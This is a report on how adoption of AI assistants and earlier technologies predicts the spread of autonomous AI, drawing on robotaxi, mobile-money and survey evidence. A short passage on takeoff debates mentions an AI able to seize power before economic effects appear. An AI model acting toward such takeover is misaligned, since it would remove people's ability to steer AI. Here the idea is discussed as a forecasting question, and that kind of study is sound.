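Its successor was used differently. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each image. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång and colleagues, 2023) reported on a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, in which AI sorted the images by risk and most went to only one radiologist. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found slightly more cancers than those using the standard method. The saving came from removing a second reader, while one radiologist stayed responsible for every result. One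 radiologist normally reads each image in the United States, so there is no second reader to remove there.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Driver assistance is among the most widely adopted forms of automation. In the United States, five features, including automatic emergency braking, were on more than 90% of new 2023 models from a group of carmakers that shares data with the road safety regulator. Products that do more of the driving sell less well. Tesla's finance chief said in October 2025 that about 12% of the company's cars had the paid version of its most advanced system, which steers, turns and changes lanes under a driver's supervision. Automatic braking prevents crashes, but in 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that systems combining steering and speed control prevent them.

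| | Driver assistance | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys it | Someone buying a car | A passenger buying a ride, while the operator pays for the car |
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | The operator |
| Where it works | Most well-marked roads | Areas that the operator has prepared and the state permits |
| Driver's time saved | None | All |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is the largest American robotaxi operator, and it chose not to offer driver assistance first. Around 2012, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways under their supervision. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said in 2017 that cameras had caught them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company decided that people stop paying attention when a system works well enough that they rarely have to act, and from then on it worked only on cars that need no driver.

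Waymo reported 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 article in Fortune. That growth is rapid, but Waymo still provides only about one in ten thousand of the trips Americans make. It operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

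On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto describes two incidents behind the decision, one in which three cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and one in which another car tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called the cars an imminent hazard because they kept entering construction zones after corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents at the closure had involved no collisions or injuries.

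Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. Rides on city streets continued. Freeway rides had been available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Safety problems had already halted them once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

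The ban is compatible with the crash figures because Waymo's cars can have far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers and still handle one unusual situation badly. The cars share software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them, which is consistent with three cars entering the same closure. Authorities can also remove a whole fleet from a road with a single order, which they cannot do to human drivers who make the same mistake. Adoption of an autonomous system can therefore fall overnight, unlike adoption of emergency braking. A car in difficulty on a city street can usually stop and wait, as a lift can, but stopping on a freeway is dangerous.

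In 2016, driver-assistance adoption would have been a poor guide to who would ride in robotaxis first and how quickly robotaxis would catch on. The early buyers of assistance were people across the country with expensive new cars. The first robotaxi passengers lived in a few areas that Waymo chose, starting with the suburbs of Phoenix, and did not need to own a car. A forecast of speed would have depended on the feature used. Emergency braking was on its way to nearly every new car, which would have suggested that robotaxis would soon be common. Low sales of the most advanced systems would have suggested little demand for self-driving cars, yet passengers took up the rides quickly wherever Waymo offered them.

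Driver assistance and robotaxis share some technology. Mass production for ordinary cars made cameras and radar cheaper, which helps anyone building a robotaxi. Tesla is also trying to turn its assistance system into an autonomous one, and in June 2025 it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in each car. If that succeeds, driver assistance will have contributed driving data and a fleet already on the road. Even then, the number of people who paid for driver assistance would be a poor guide to how soon the employee could leave the car, because that depends on how well the software handles situations like a closed lane and on whether a regulator is satisfied.

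## Whether users must pass through the weaker tool first

A person can ride in a robotaxi without ever having used driver assistance. It is less clear that a firm can hand its insurance claims to an agent without first having worked with an assistant. If firms have to learn on assistants, agents can spread only as fast as firms finish learning, so slow adoption of assistants is strong evidence that agents will also spread slowly. If firms can skip that stage, many may go from little use of AI to heavy use in one step.

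### What a precursor teaches

An insurer whose clerks have used an assistant for two years knows which claims the assistant tends to get wrong. It also has a record of what the assistant proposed and what the clerks sent instead, which it can use to test or train an agent. Its managers have watched the error rate and have some idea of how far to trust such a system. A competitor that starts with an agent has to learn all this while the agent is already settling claims.

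The competitor can make up part of the gap quickly. Suppose managers will let an agent work alone only when they are 95% sure that it makes a mistake on fewer than one claim in a hundred. The agent must then process about 300 test claims without a mistake, because an agent with a 1% error rate would do so only 5% of the time. Any insurer with well-kept files can take these claims from its archive. The assistant's past accuracy is weak evidence about the agent, which is a different system. Staff judgement takes longer to develop, but the firm needs less of it if few staff will work with the agent.

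Practice with an older technology can also hold people back. *Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (Comin and Hobijn, 2003) describes how British cotton mills in the nineteenth century used the older mule spindle because many workers there had the special skills it required. America had few such workers, so its mills took up the ring spindle, which spun continuously. The two countries differed until after the First World War, when further improvements made the ring clearly better. Economists call skill tied to one version of a technology *vintage human capital*, and the people who have the most of it lose the most by switching.

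### Old and new technologies in 23 countries

Comin and Hobijn tested whether countries that used an old technology heavily used its successor more or less than other countries did. Their data cover 25 technologies in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. Where they could, they paired a technology with its precursor, such as cars with passenger railways. They then compared countries' use of the newer technology with their use of the older one five years earlier, controlling for income, schooling, openness to trade and type of government.

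On average, a country with 10% more use of a precursor technology had 1.6% to 3.6% more use of its successor, depending on how the calculation treats income. The relationship varied widely between kinds of technology.

| Kind of technology | Sequence | Coefficient on the precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Mass communication | Newspapers, radio, television | 0.25 |
| Transport | Railways, road vehicles, aircraft | 0.12 |
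| Telecommunications | Post, telegrams, telephones, mobile phones | −0.15 (could be zero) |
| Steel | Bessemer, open-hearth and basic oxygen processes | −0.40 |

A coefficient of 0.25 means that 10% more of the precursor was associated with about 2.5% more of the successor. In steel, countries that relied heavily on the older process were slower to adopt the newer one. A steelmaker with working furnaces has a reason to keep them, as factory owners did with steam engines. But the steel data exaggerate the effect because they are shares of output, so a large share for one process leaves less for the others.

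These results give only limited support to the idea that countries must adopt a precursor first. Income alone explains about 24% of the differences in adoption, and rich, well-run countries adopt most technologies early. The controls remove some of this influence, but a country with unusually good managers or reliable courts might adopt both radio and television early without one having helped the other. All 23 countries also ended up rich, so the sample leaves out the poorer countries where leapfrogging is most likely.

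Comin and Hobijn also looked at a case where the old equipment was gone. German steel output in 1946 was 86% below its 1938 level, compared with 36% in the rest of Europe, and it then grew by 375% in fifteen years. German firms could have rebuilt with the most modern processes, but they relied more than other Europeans on Bessemer steel, the oldest process. Losing the old equipment was not enough to make them skip to the newest processes, perhaps because engineers, suppliers and customers still knew the old methods.

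A precursor can also create opponents of its successor. In the same data, military rule and strong legislatures were associated with slower adoption of technologies that had a precursor, but had no clear effect on the others. Comin and Hobijn attribute this to lobbying by people who earn their living from the old technology. In later work, they again found that institutions affect technologies with a precursor differently from those without one. If lobbying is the reason, a profession that has built its work around an assistant might resist an agent more effectively than one that never used AI.

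### Technology in 1500 and today

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) tested persistence over far longer periods. They scored the territories of more than 100 modern countries from 0 to 1 by which technologies people there used in 1000 BC, in AD 1 and in 1500, before European colonisation. The list for 1500 includes paper, printing, steel, firearms, ploughs and ocean-going ships.

The 1500 score alone explains 18% of the differences in income per person in 2002. It predicts income poorly for the United States, Canada and Australia, which had some of the lowest scores in 1500 and are now among the richest countries. When Comin and colleagues scored each country by where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500, the score explained 50% of the differences. Moving from the lowest score to the highest is associated with a 26-fold difference in income, or 6-fold to 13-fold after allowing for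 geography.

A lasting advantage such as good institutions could produce the same pattern, so they also compared sectors within each country. If institutions explained everything, a country that was ahead in transport but behind in communications in 1500 should have no particular lead in transport now. After removing country-wide effects, they found that a one-point lead in a sector in 1500 goes with a lead of about 0.3 points in that sector today. They read this as evidence that knowing an older technology makes the next one easier to adopt, though they do not claim to have proved causation.

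This is weak evidence for forecasts about agents. A 500-year lead in shipping consists mostly of accumulated general knowledge, and a firm can have plenty of that without ever buying an AI assistant. Comin and colleagues think their results explain past differences better than they predict future ones. Their scores for 1500 record only whether people in a territory used a technology, whereas countries now differ mainly in how much they use it.

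### Skipping a stage

Sub-Saharan Africa had about 1.5 landlines per 100 people in 2000, when the United States had more than 60. Mobile subscriptions in sub-Saharan Africa then rose from about 2 per 100 people to about 45 by 2010. (Some people had more than one, so fewer than 45% had a phone.) A forecast of mobile adoption based on landlines would have been too low by a factor of about thirty. Telephone companies had never found it worthwhile to run wires to most African homes, but a mobile mast could serve thousands of people, and customers could pay in advance in small amounts.

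Mobile money followed a similar path. In March 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, which lets people send money by text message and deposit or withdraw cash at local shops that act as its agents. By the end of 2009 Kenya had about 23,000 of these agents and about 1,000 bank branches. The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed the same Kenyan households twice and found that the share using M-PESA rose from 43% in 2008 to 70% about a year later.

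Kenyans who skipped bank branches and went straight to mobile money already had phones, and Safaricom already had shops that sold airtime. Handsets were cheap for African users because richer customers elsewhere had paid for years of development, so the people who benefited most had not gone through the earlier stages themselves. Firms might skip assistants in the same way if developers have already learned from other firms' use of them.

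Other attempts to skip a stage failed because the necessary infrastructure or support was missing. Peru bought more than 800,000 cheap laptops for schoolchildren, many of them in rural areas that had never had computers in classrooms. Economists at the Inter-American Development Bank ran a randomised trial in about 300 rural primary schools. Pupils in the schools with laptops did no better in maths or language. Hardly any of the schools had internet access, and teachers had little help in using the laptops in lessons.

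M-PESA failed in South Africa for lack of demand. The phone company Vodacom launched it there in 2010, hoping for ten million users, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active ones. Most South African adults already had a bank account, so mobile money offered them less than it offered Kenyans. Leapfrogging was easier where few people had the earlier technology.

An AI agent that needs only an internet connection and access to files is like the mobile phone, which people could adopt without first having a landline. An agent that needs clean records, written procedures and staff who can judge its work is, in a firm without them, like a laptop in a school without internet. A firm can put these in place without using an assistant, but using one may prompt it to do so.

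### Waiting for a better version

Some users could benefit from the weaker tool today and still choose to skip it. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 paper, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that economists had neglected how much buyers' decisions depend on the improvements they expect. A firm may wait for a much better product just as it would wait for a lower price, which is the case David and Olsen worked out.

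Suppose an AI assistant would save a firm $60,000 a year, after a one-off cost of $100,000 for training staff and connecting its records. The firm expects an agent to go on sale in a year that will save $200,000 a year, with the same one-off cost. Ignoring interest, it has these choices over five years:

| Plan | Savings | One-off costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the assistant and keep it | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
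| Buy the assistant, switch to the agent after a year | $860,000 | $200,000 | $660,000 |
| Wait a year, then buy the agent | $800,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

The assistant would pay for itself in twenty months, but the agent is only a year away, so the firm should wait. One year of savings does not cover set-up costs that the firm will soon have to pay again. If the agent were two years away, the assistant would save $120,000 in the meantime and be worth buying. If firms held off because the agent was close, low adoption of the assistant would be a sign of fast progress, though a forecaster might take it as a sign that the technology is unimportant.

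The answer also depends on how much of the preparation carries over. If more than 40% of the money a firm spends preparing for the assistant also prepares it for the agent, the firm should buy the assistant now and switch later.

Firms rarely know when the better version will arrive. Balcer and Lippman modelled this uncertainty in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984). In their model, improvements arrive at unpredictable times, and a firm revises its expectations as time passes without one. It buys the best available version once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If no improvement comes for a while, the firm may buy a version it previously turned down, even though neither the product nor the price has changed.

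Suppose, in the example, that the agent will arrive either in a year or not within the five years. The firm should wait if it thinks the agent is more than 60% likely to arrive in a year. A firm that puts the chance at 70% waits, sees no agent, lowers its estimate for the following year to 40%, and buys the assistant. Disappointing progress can therefore speed up adoption of a precursor.

The evidence that firms behave like this comes mostly from outside AI. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) tested a model of such decisions and found support for Rosenberg's argument. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the field, describes a possible case. The basic oxygen furnace was a major advance in steelmaking when it appeared in 1949, but the first major American producer waited until 1964 to use it. The furnace made up only 12% of American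 steel capacity by 1968, and 80% by 1980. One economist whom Hoppe cites thinks that firms may have been waiting for the new process to improve. But firms would also have delayed if managers were complacent or did not want to scrap their old furnaces, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Competition can push firms to adopt early or to wait. Hoppe describes models in which the first firm to adopt takes customers from its rivals, so each has a reason to move early. In other models, firms have a reason to let a rival go first and learn from its mistakes. An insurer might therefore delay using an AI agent to handle claims until another insurer has found out what regulators will accept.

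Firms usually rent AI assistants by the month, so they can cancel when something better appears, but they cannot recover what they spent on redesigning their work. Waiting for something better should therefore have little effect on how many firms use assistants and a larger effect on how deeply they build them into their work. Widespread but light use fits this pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that assistants are not yet worth using more.

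### Drop-in remote workers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea of skipping a stage to the whole economy. His June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called it plausible that AI would match human experts in most intellectual work by 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, he expected AI that could substitute for a remote worker, and thought it a mistake to imagine only a much smarter ChatGPT. This "drop-in remote worker" would have its own computer, read the firm's messages and take on projects as a new colleague does.

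Aschenbrenner thought that fitting weaker models into firms would take a lot of tedious work, and that the drop-in worker might arrive before firms had finished it. The economic effect of AI could then jump. If firms need four years to get the full benefit of an assistant released in 2023, but only one year for an agent released in 2026, both benefits arrive in 2027 and three years of technical progress reach the economy at once. If firms also need four years for the agent, its benefits arrive in 2030 and there is no jump.

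His conclusion therefore depends on people adopting agents much faster than they adopt assistants, which Patel expects and Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Some readers thought his forecast was too cautious. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a commentary on the essay, accepts for the sake of argument that drop-in workers will arrive, and calls the pace he forecast after that "strangely slow".

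### Whether weaker AI transforms the economy first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had argued for the opposite pattern in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to changing the world very quickly.) He reasoned that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, so developers should be able to make a somewhat weaker AI before they make one that matches people at everything. The weaker one would have almost as large an effect, so the economy should already be changing dramatically when the stronger one arrives.

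Christiano turned this into a test. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output should double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

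The argument is persuasive about what developers can build but weaker about what customers will use, because a valuable system affects output only after firms adopt it. If each version takes three years to spread and a much better one follows after one year, firms may skip several versions and the four-year doubling may never appear. Slow adoption of assistants therefore weakens Christiano's forecast, but an abrupt change could still come later.

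Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied to the post in September 2021 and then debated Christiano directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about the word "slow". Christiano had presented slow takeoff as the view that AI will matter sooner. Yudkowsky called this "disingenuous" because people who hold the view usually expect large effects to come later in calendar time, and early only relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems.

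Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a slightly weaker system must have slightly smaller effects. He compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom causes 0.99 others to split on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.01, the reaction grows until something stops it. This extreme form of the threshold model implies that sales of AI assistants are almost useless for predicting what more capable systems will do. He expected regulation to keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so economic output might look fairly normal until very late.

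The nuclear comparison fits some uses of AI better than others. An AI that could do all of its developers' research might well cross such a threshold. A system that settles insurance claims does not improve itself by doing so, and its effects should grow roughly in proportion to the number of claims it can handle reliably.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth. He cared most about the point of no return, after which people could no longer change how AI affects the future. He thought this would probably come before growth speeds up, since an AI that could seize power would not have to wait for ordinary firms to buy it. If so, even a perfect forecast of how agents will spread through the economy would not show when that point comes.

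By late 2026, the evidence on supply favoured Christiano. Developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and sold them to very many people. Revenue has also climbed steeply, but Anthropic's in 2025 was less than 0.01% of world output. World output has kept growing by about 3% a year, so a four-year doubling has not begun.

That does not settle the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour, because both men expected a period in which AI improved and output barely moved, and they differ over what comes next. Aschenbrenner's forecast of an abrupt jump is also untested, as 2027 has yet to arrive. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked his other predictions and found him more convincing on computing power and energy than on politics. His trends in computing power cannot show whether firms can take on an agent without years of practice on assistants, because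 that depends on how organisations work.

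## What the adoption figures for AI assistants show

Using assistant adoption to predict the adoption of autonomous AI requires an accurate figure for assistants. Figures published since late 2025 range from about 3% to 78%, and their publishers count different things, such as licences, firms, workers or payments. The US Census Bureau, which produces the most widely quoted series, also changed its question twice within a year.

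### Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Businesses have been able to buy it since November 2023, at a list price of $30 per user per month on top of their existing subscription. A licence for one user is called a *seat*.

In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed for the first time how many Microsoft 365 Copilot seats it had sold. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, compared the 15 million seats with the company's 450 million commercial subscriptions. The 15 million excludes employees who use the free version, Copilot Chat, as well as consumers. Microsoft said that several times as many employees used Copilot Chat as had paid seats.

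| Reported in | Paid seats | Share of commercial subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 7% |
| October 2026 | No figure | – |

Microsoft took a little over two years to sell the first 15 million seats and six months to sell the next 15 million. If sales continue at the pace of those six months, half of subscribers will have a seat in early 2033. If sales instead follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, half will have one by the spring of 2028. Three data points are too few to choose between these forecasts, and the true ceiling may be far lower.

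Lower prices may explain part of the rise. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that many customers now get 20% to 40% off and pay $18 to $24. In the threshold model, the discount alone would lead more firms to adopt. Microsoft also sells Copilot in a $99 bundle with security and management software, so some firms pay for seats they might not have bought separately.

Organisations also buy seats in large blocks. On its July results call, Microsoft (2026) reported that NHS England was rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff, that the bank HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats, and that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than sevenfold in a year. A large organisation adds few seats while it runs a trial and then hundreds of thousands when it signs a contract, so the seat count lags behind interest.

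Employees do not necessarily use the AI assistant seats their companies pay for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, but he did not define engagement. He also said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, and that new customers now take days instead of months to reach "high usage", which means that more than 80% of their users are active in a given month. An employee could presumably count as active by opening Copilot once that month.

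In October Microsoft gave growth rates for Copilot but no new seat count. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Without a starting number, fivefold growth could mean a rise from one million to five million or from five million to 25 million. Microsoft is also adding charges based on how much work Copilot does, which will make seats a poorer measure of spending. Its finance chief expects office customers to accept those charges more slowly than programmers have.

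Copilot's share also leaves out office workers who use ChatGPT instead, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that workers are slow to adopt assistants. In January an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, the advisory firm that employs Foley, pointed out that OpenAI had about 35 million paying users by the summer of 2025, though most were consumers.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. These are drawn from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business receives the survey about once every twelve weeks. About 20,000 businesses replied to each round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), published by the Federal Reserve.

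From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years. In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI use "in any of its business functions", so a factory that used a chatbot for marketing but no AI in production could now answer yes. The share jumped to about 18%, with increases of 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services.

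Two months before that change, the investment firm Apollo Global Management had published a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Use among firms with at least 250 employees had peaked at about 14% in the summer of 2025 and then fallen to about 12%. A year later, the programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and found that 40.7% of these firms reported using AI by early October 2026.

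Much of the difference between 12% and 40.7% comes from the broader question, so these figures don't show that use more than tripled. But Willison's chart puts large firms at about 30% in February 2026, under the same wording as the October figure. Use among them therefore rose by about a third in eight months, while readers of Apollo's heading would have expected a decline. It is hard to tell whether large firms really cut back in the summer of 2025, because the bureau dropped the old question soon afterwards.

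The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and notes that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with ones that include marketing, coding, forecasting and customer service. A shop owner might answer yes because the new examples are easier to recognise, or no because nothing in the shop seems advanced enough to be superintelligence. A change in the figures after October 2026 may therefore not reflect a change in use.

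The bureau has also twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms that adopted AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, while 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new workflows. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the same survey, firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in changing their operations. Employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear link with cuts after the researchers allowed for those two factors. The number of firms that use AI is therefore a poor guide to its effect on jobs,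 which depends more on how thoroughly firms have reorganised around it.

### Why other surveys find much higher adoption

Other American surveys from the same few weeks produced very different results.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
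| Survey of workers, November 2025 | Share of workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Some of the gap arises because some figures count firms and others count employees. If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth firm has 410, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 82% of employees work at a firm that does. In the United States, fewer than 1% of firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms provide 56% of the jobs, and they use AI more than small firms do.

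Allen thinks such differences in sampling and counting are the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting firms by their number of employees raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the 78% figure from executives. Allen also suggests other causes. Firms may assume that the Census Bureau is interested only in substantial use, and about a tenth of its respondents answer that they do not know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firm is using AI to become more efficient.

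The executive survey is the American part of *Firm Data on AI*, in which Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They recruited respondents with help from central banks. The 69% of firms that used AI is an average across the four countries, which ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

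In the same survey, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, though they expected larger effects over the next three. But many of these firms had used AI for only a small part of the past three years. The average of 1.5 hours a week measures the executives' own use, and a finance director may seldom open an assistant that the firm's customer service staff use all day.

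Executives and company surveys can also miss what employees do with their own accounts. The Census working paper reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, although only 18% of firms used it in a business function. In Britain, the law firm CMS contrasts the 55% of employees who use AI for work or education with the 35% of firms that report using it. Unofficial use cannot explain all of that difference, because some of those employees use AI only for study and because large employers adopt AI more often. Allen doubts that unapproved use is still a major reason American surveys disagree, because so many executives now report using AI.

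### Payments to AI companies

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, estimates adoption from what its customers spend. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of them were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Unlike survey answers, payment records don't depend on memory or question wording. But young technology firms make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of American businesses in general, and the records leave out free tools and the AI features built into other software. A firm with one subscription also counts as much as a firm with ten thousand.

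The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, but overall adoption kept rising. Over the same months Anthropic's share rose sharply, until more firms paid Anthropic than any other provider in the index. OpenAI's plateau could therefore be mistaken for the top of an S-curve for all assistants. Like Copilot's seat count, OpenAI's sales alone would have been a misleading indicator for assistants in general.

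### The British figures

The British government repeated its survey of AI use in 2026, interviewing 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). The share of businesses using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Among larger firms, it was 52%.

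Most of this use was shallow. Firms mainly used AI to generate text, most often for administration, and only 14% of businesses considered it highly or critically important to their operations. Half of the adopters reported a modest productivity gain. Costs had fallen at 24% of adopters and risen at 9%, while 64% had seen no immediate effect.

Firms' reasons for holding back fit both models of diffusion. Among firms planning to adopt AI, 78% cited limited skills or understanding of what to use it for, as the contagion model would predict. Among non-adopters, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case, as the threshold model would predict. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% in a year. They may have learned more about AI, or it may have become more useful.

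Three other surveys of British firms give different levels, but all of them show growth.

| Survey | Firms covered | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | All sizes | 16% (2025) | 32% (early 2026) |
| Office for National Statistics | Ten or more employees | 12% (2023) | 35% (2026) |
| British Chambers of Commerce | Nearly 700 small and medium-sized firms | About a third (2025) | Over half (early 2026) |
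| *Firm Data on AI* | Firms whose executives took part | 61% (2025) | 71% (winter 2025–26) |

The second row comes from The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026), which also reports that the average adopter used only 1.6 AI tools. The third comes from *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026). Comparing the earliest figure in one row with the latest in another could give anything from a fall to a sixfold rise.

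The government's results were also old by the time the department published them on 29 October 2026, six months after the last interview. If use kept doubling every year, it would have risen from 32% to about 45% by then.

### How often people use assistants

The best evidence on American workers comes from a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday.

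By November 2025, according to Allen's summary of their data, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job at least occasionally, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% used it daily. Daily use had risen by 2.9 percentage points in a year, although Citadel Securities described it as stable. That rise is small as a share of all workers, but it increased the number of daily users by about a third.

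Two other surveys support the estimate that about one worker in eight uses AI daily. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that 13% used AI every day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The poll's headline figure of 50% includes people who use AI only a few times a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (August 2026) reports that 24% of workers who used AI at work had used it every day in the previous week and 30% had not used it at all that week. If about 45% of workers use AI for their job, as in the newest data from Bick and colleagues, that 24% is about 11% of all workers.

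People also use assistants for a narrow range of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in each of more than 80% of occupations. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. In the Census Bureau's survey of workers, 25% of those who had used AI in the previous week thought it had saved them less than an hour, and 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours, which is at most 5% of a 40-hour week.

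Hours of use will become a less informative measure as assistants turn into agents. A clerk who spends three hours a week drafting letters with an assistant counts as a heavier user than one who spends ten minutes giving an agent a job that it works on all night.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues compare the adoption of technologies at the same number of years after each one's first mass-market product launched. For personal computers that product was the IBM PC in 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT in November 2022. Their newest data allow a comparison three years after each launch.

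| Three years after launch | Personal computers (1984) | Generative AI (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it | 20% | 56% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 25% | 41% |

By the second quarter of 2026, generative AI adoption had reached 62% overall and 45% for work, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The 25% figure for 1984 comes from *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). It covers computers of every kind, including terminals connected to a mainframe, so it probably overstates personal computer use that year.

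*Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that personal computers took about twenty years from 1981 to reach most American homes, and that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells an assistant and so has an interest in reporting fast adoption, but Bick and colleagues' independent survey also found that more than half of adults were using generative AI within three years.

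The comparison between computers and generative AI depends on the start date chosen for each. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* counts computers from Intel's microprocessor, which means they took fourteen years to reach a quarter of workers. Counted from the IBM PC, they took three. The start date for AI is also uncertain, because developers could pay to use OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Counted from 2020, generative AI took about six years to reach 45% of workers, which is still faster than computers counted from the microprocessor.

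Narayanan and Kapoor objected that generative AI was also cheaper. An IBM PC cost more than $1,500, whereas many people use ChatGPT for free. Assistants built on people's existing use of computers and the internet, much as smartphones built on their use of ordinary mobile phones. Agents sold to people who already use an assistant would have the same advantage.

### Which measures are slow

The answer differs from one measure to another.

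| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Is it slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults who use generative AI | 52% (spring 2025) | 62% (spring 2026) | No |
| American workers who use it for their job | 35% (spring 2025) | 45% (spring 2026) | No |
| American firms with 250 or more employees that use AI | About 30% (February 2026) | 41% (October 2026) | No |
| American firms with fewer than 50 employees that use AI | No comparable figure | 21% to 24% (October 2026) | The level is low |
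| British businesses that use AI | 16% (early 2025) | 32% (early 2026) | No, but from a low start |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, as a share of subscriptions | 3% (January 2026) | 7% (July 2026) | The level is low, the growth fast |
| American workers who use generative AI every workday | 9% (late 2024) | 12% (late 2025) | Yes |
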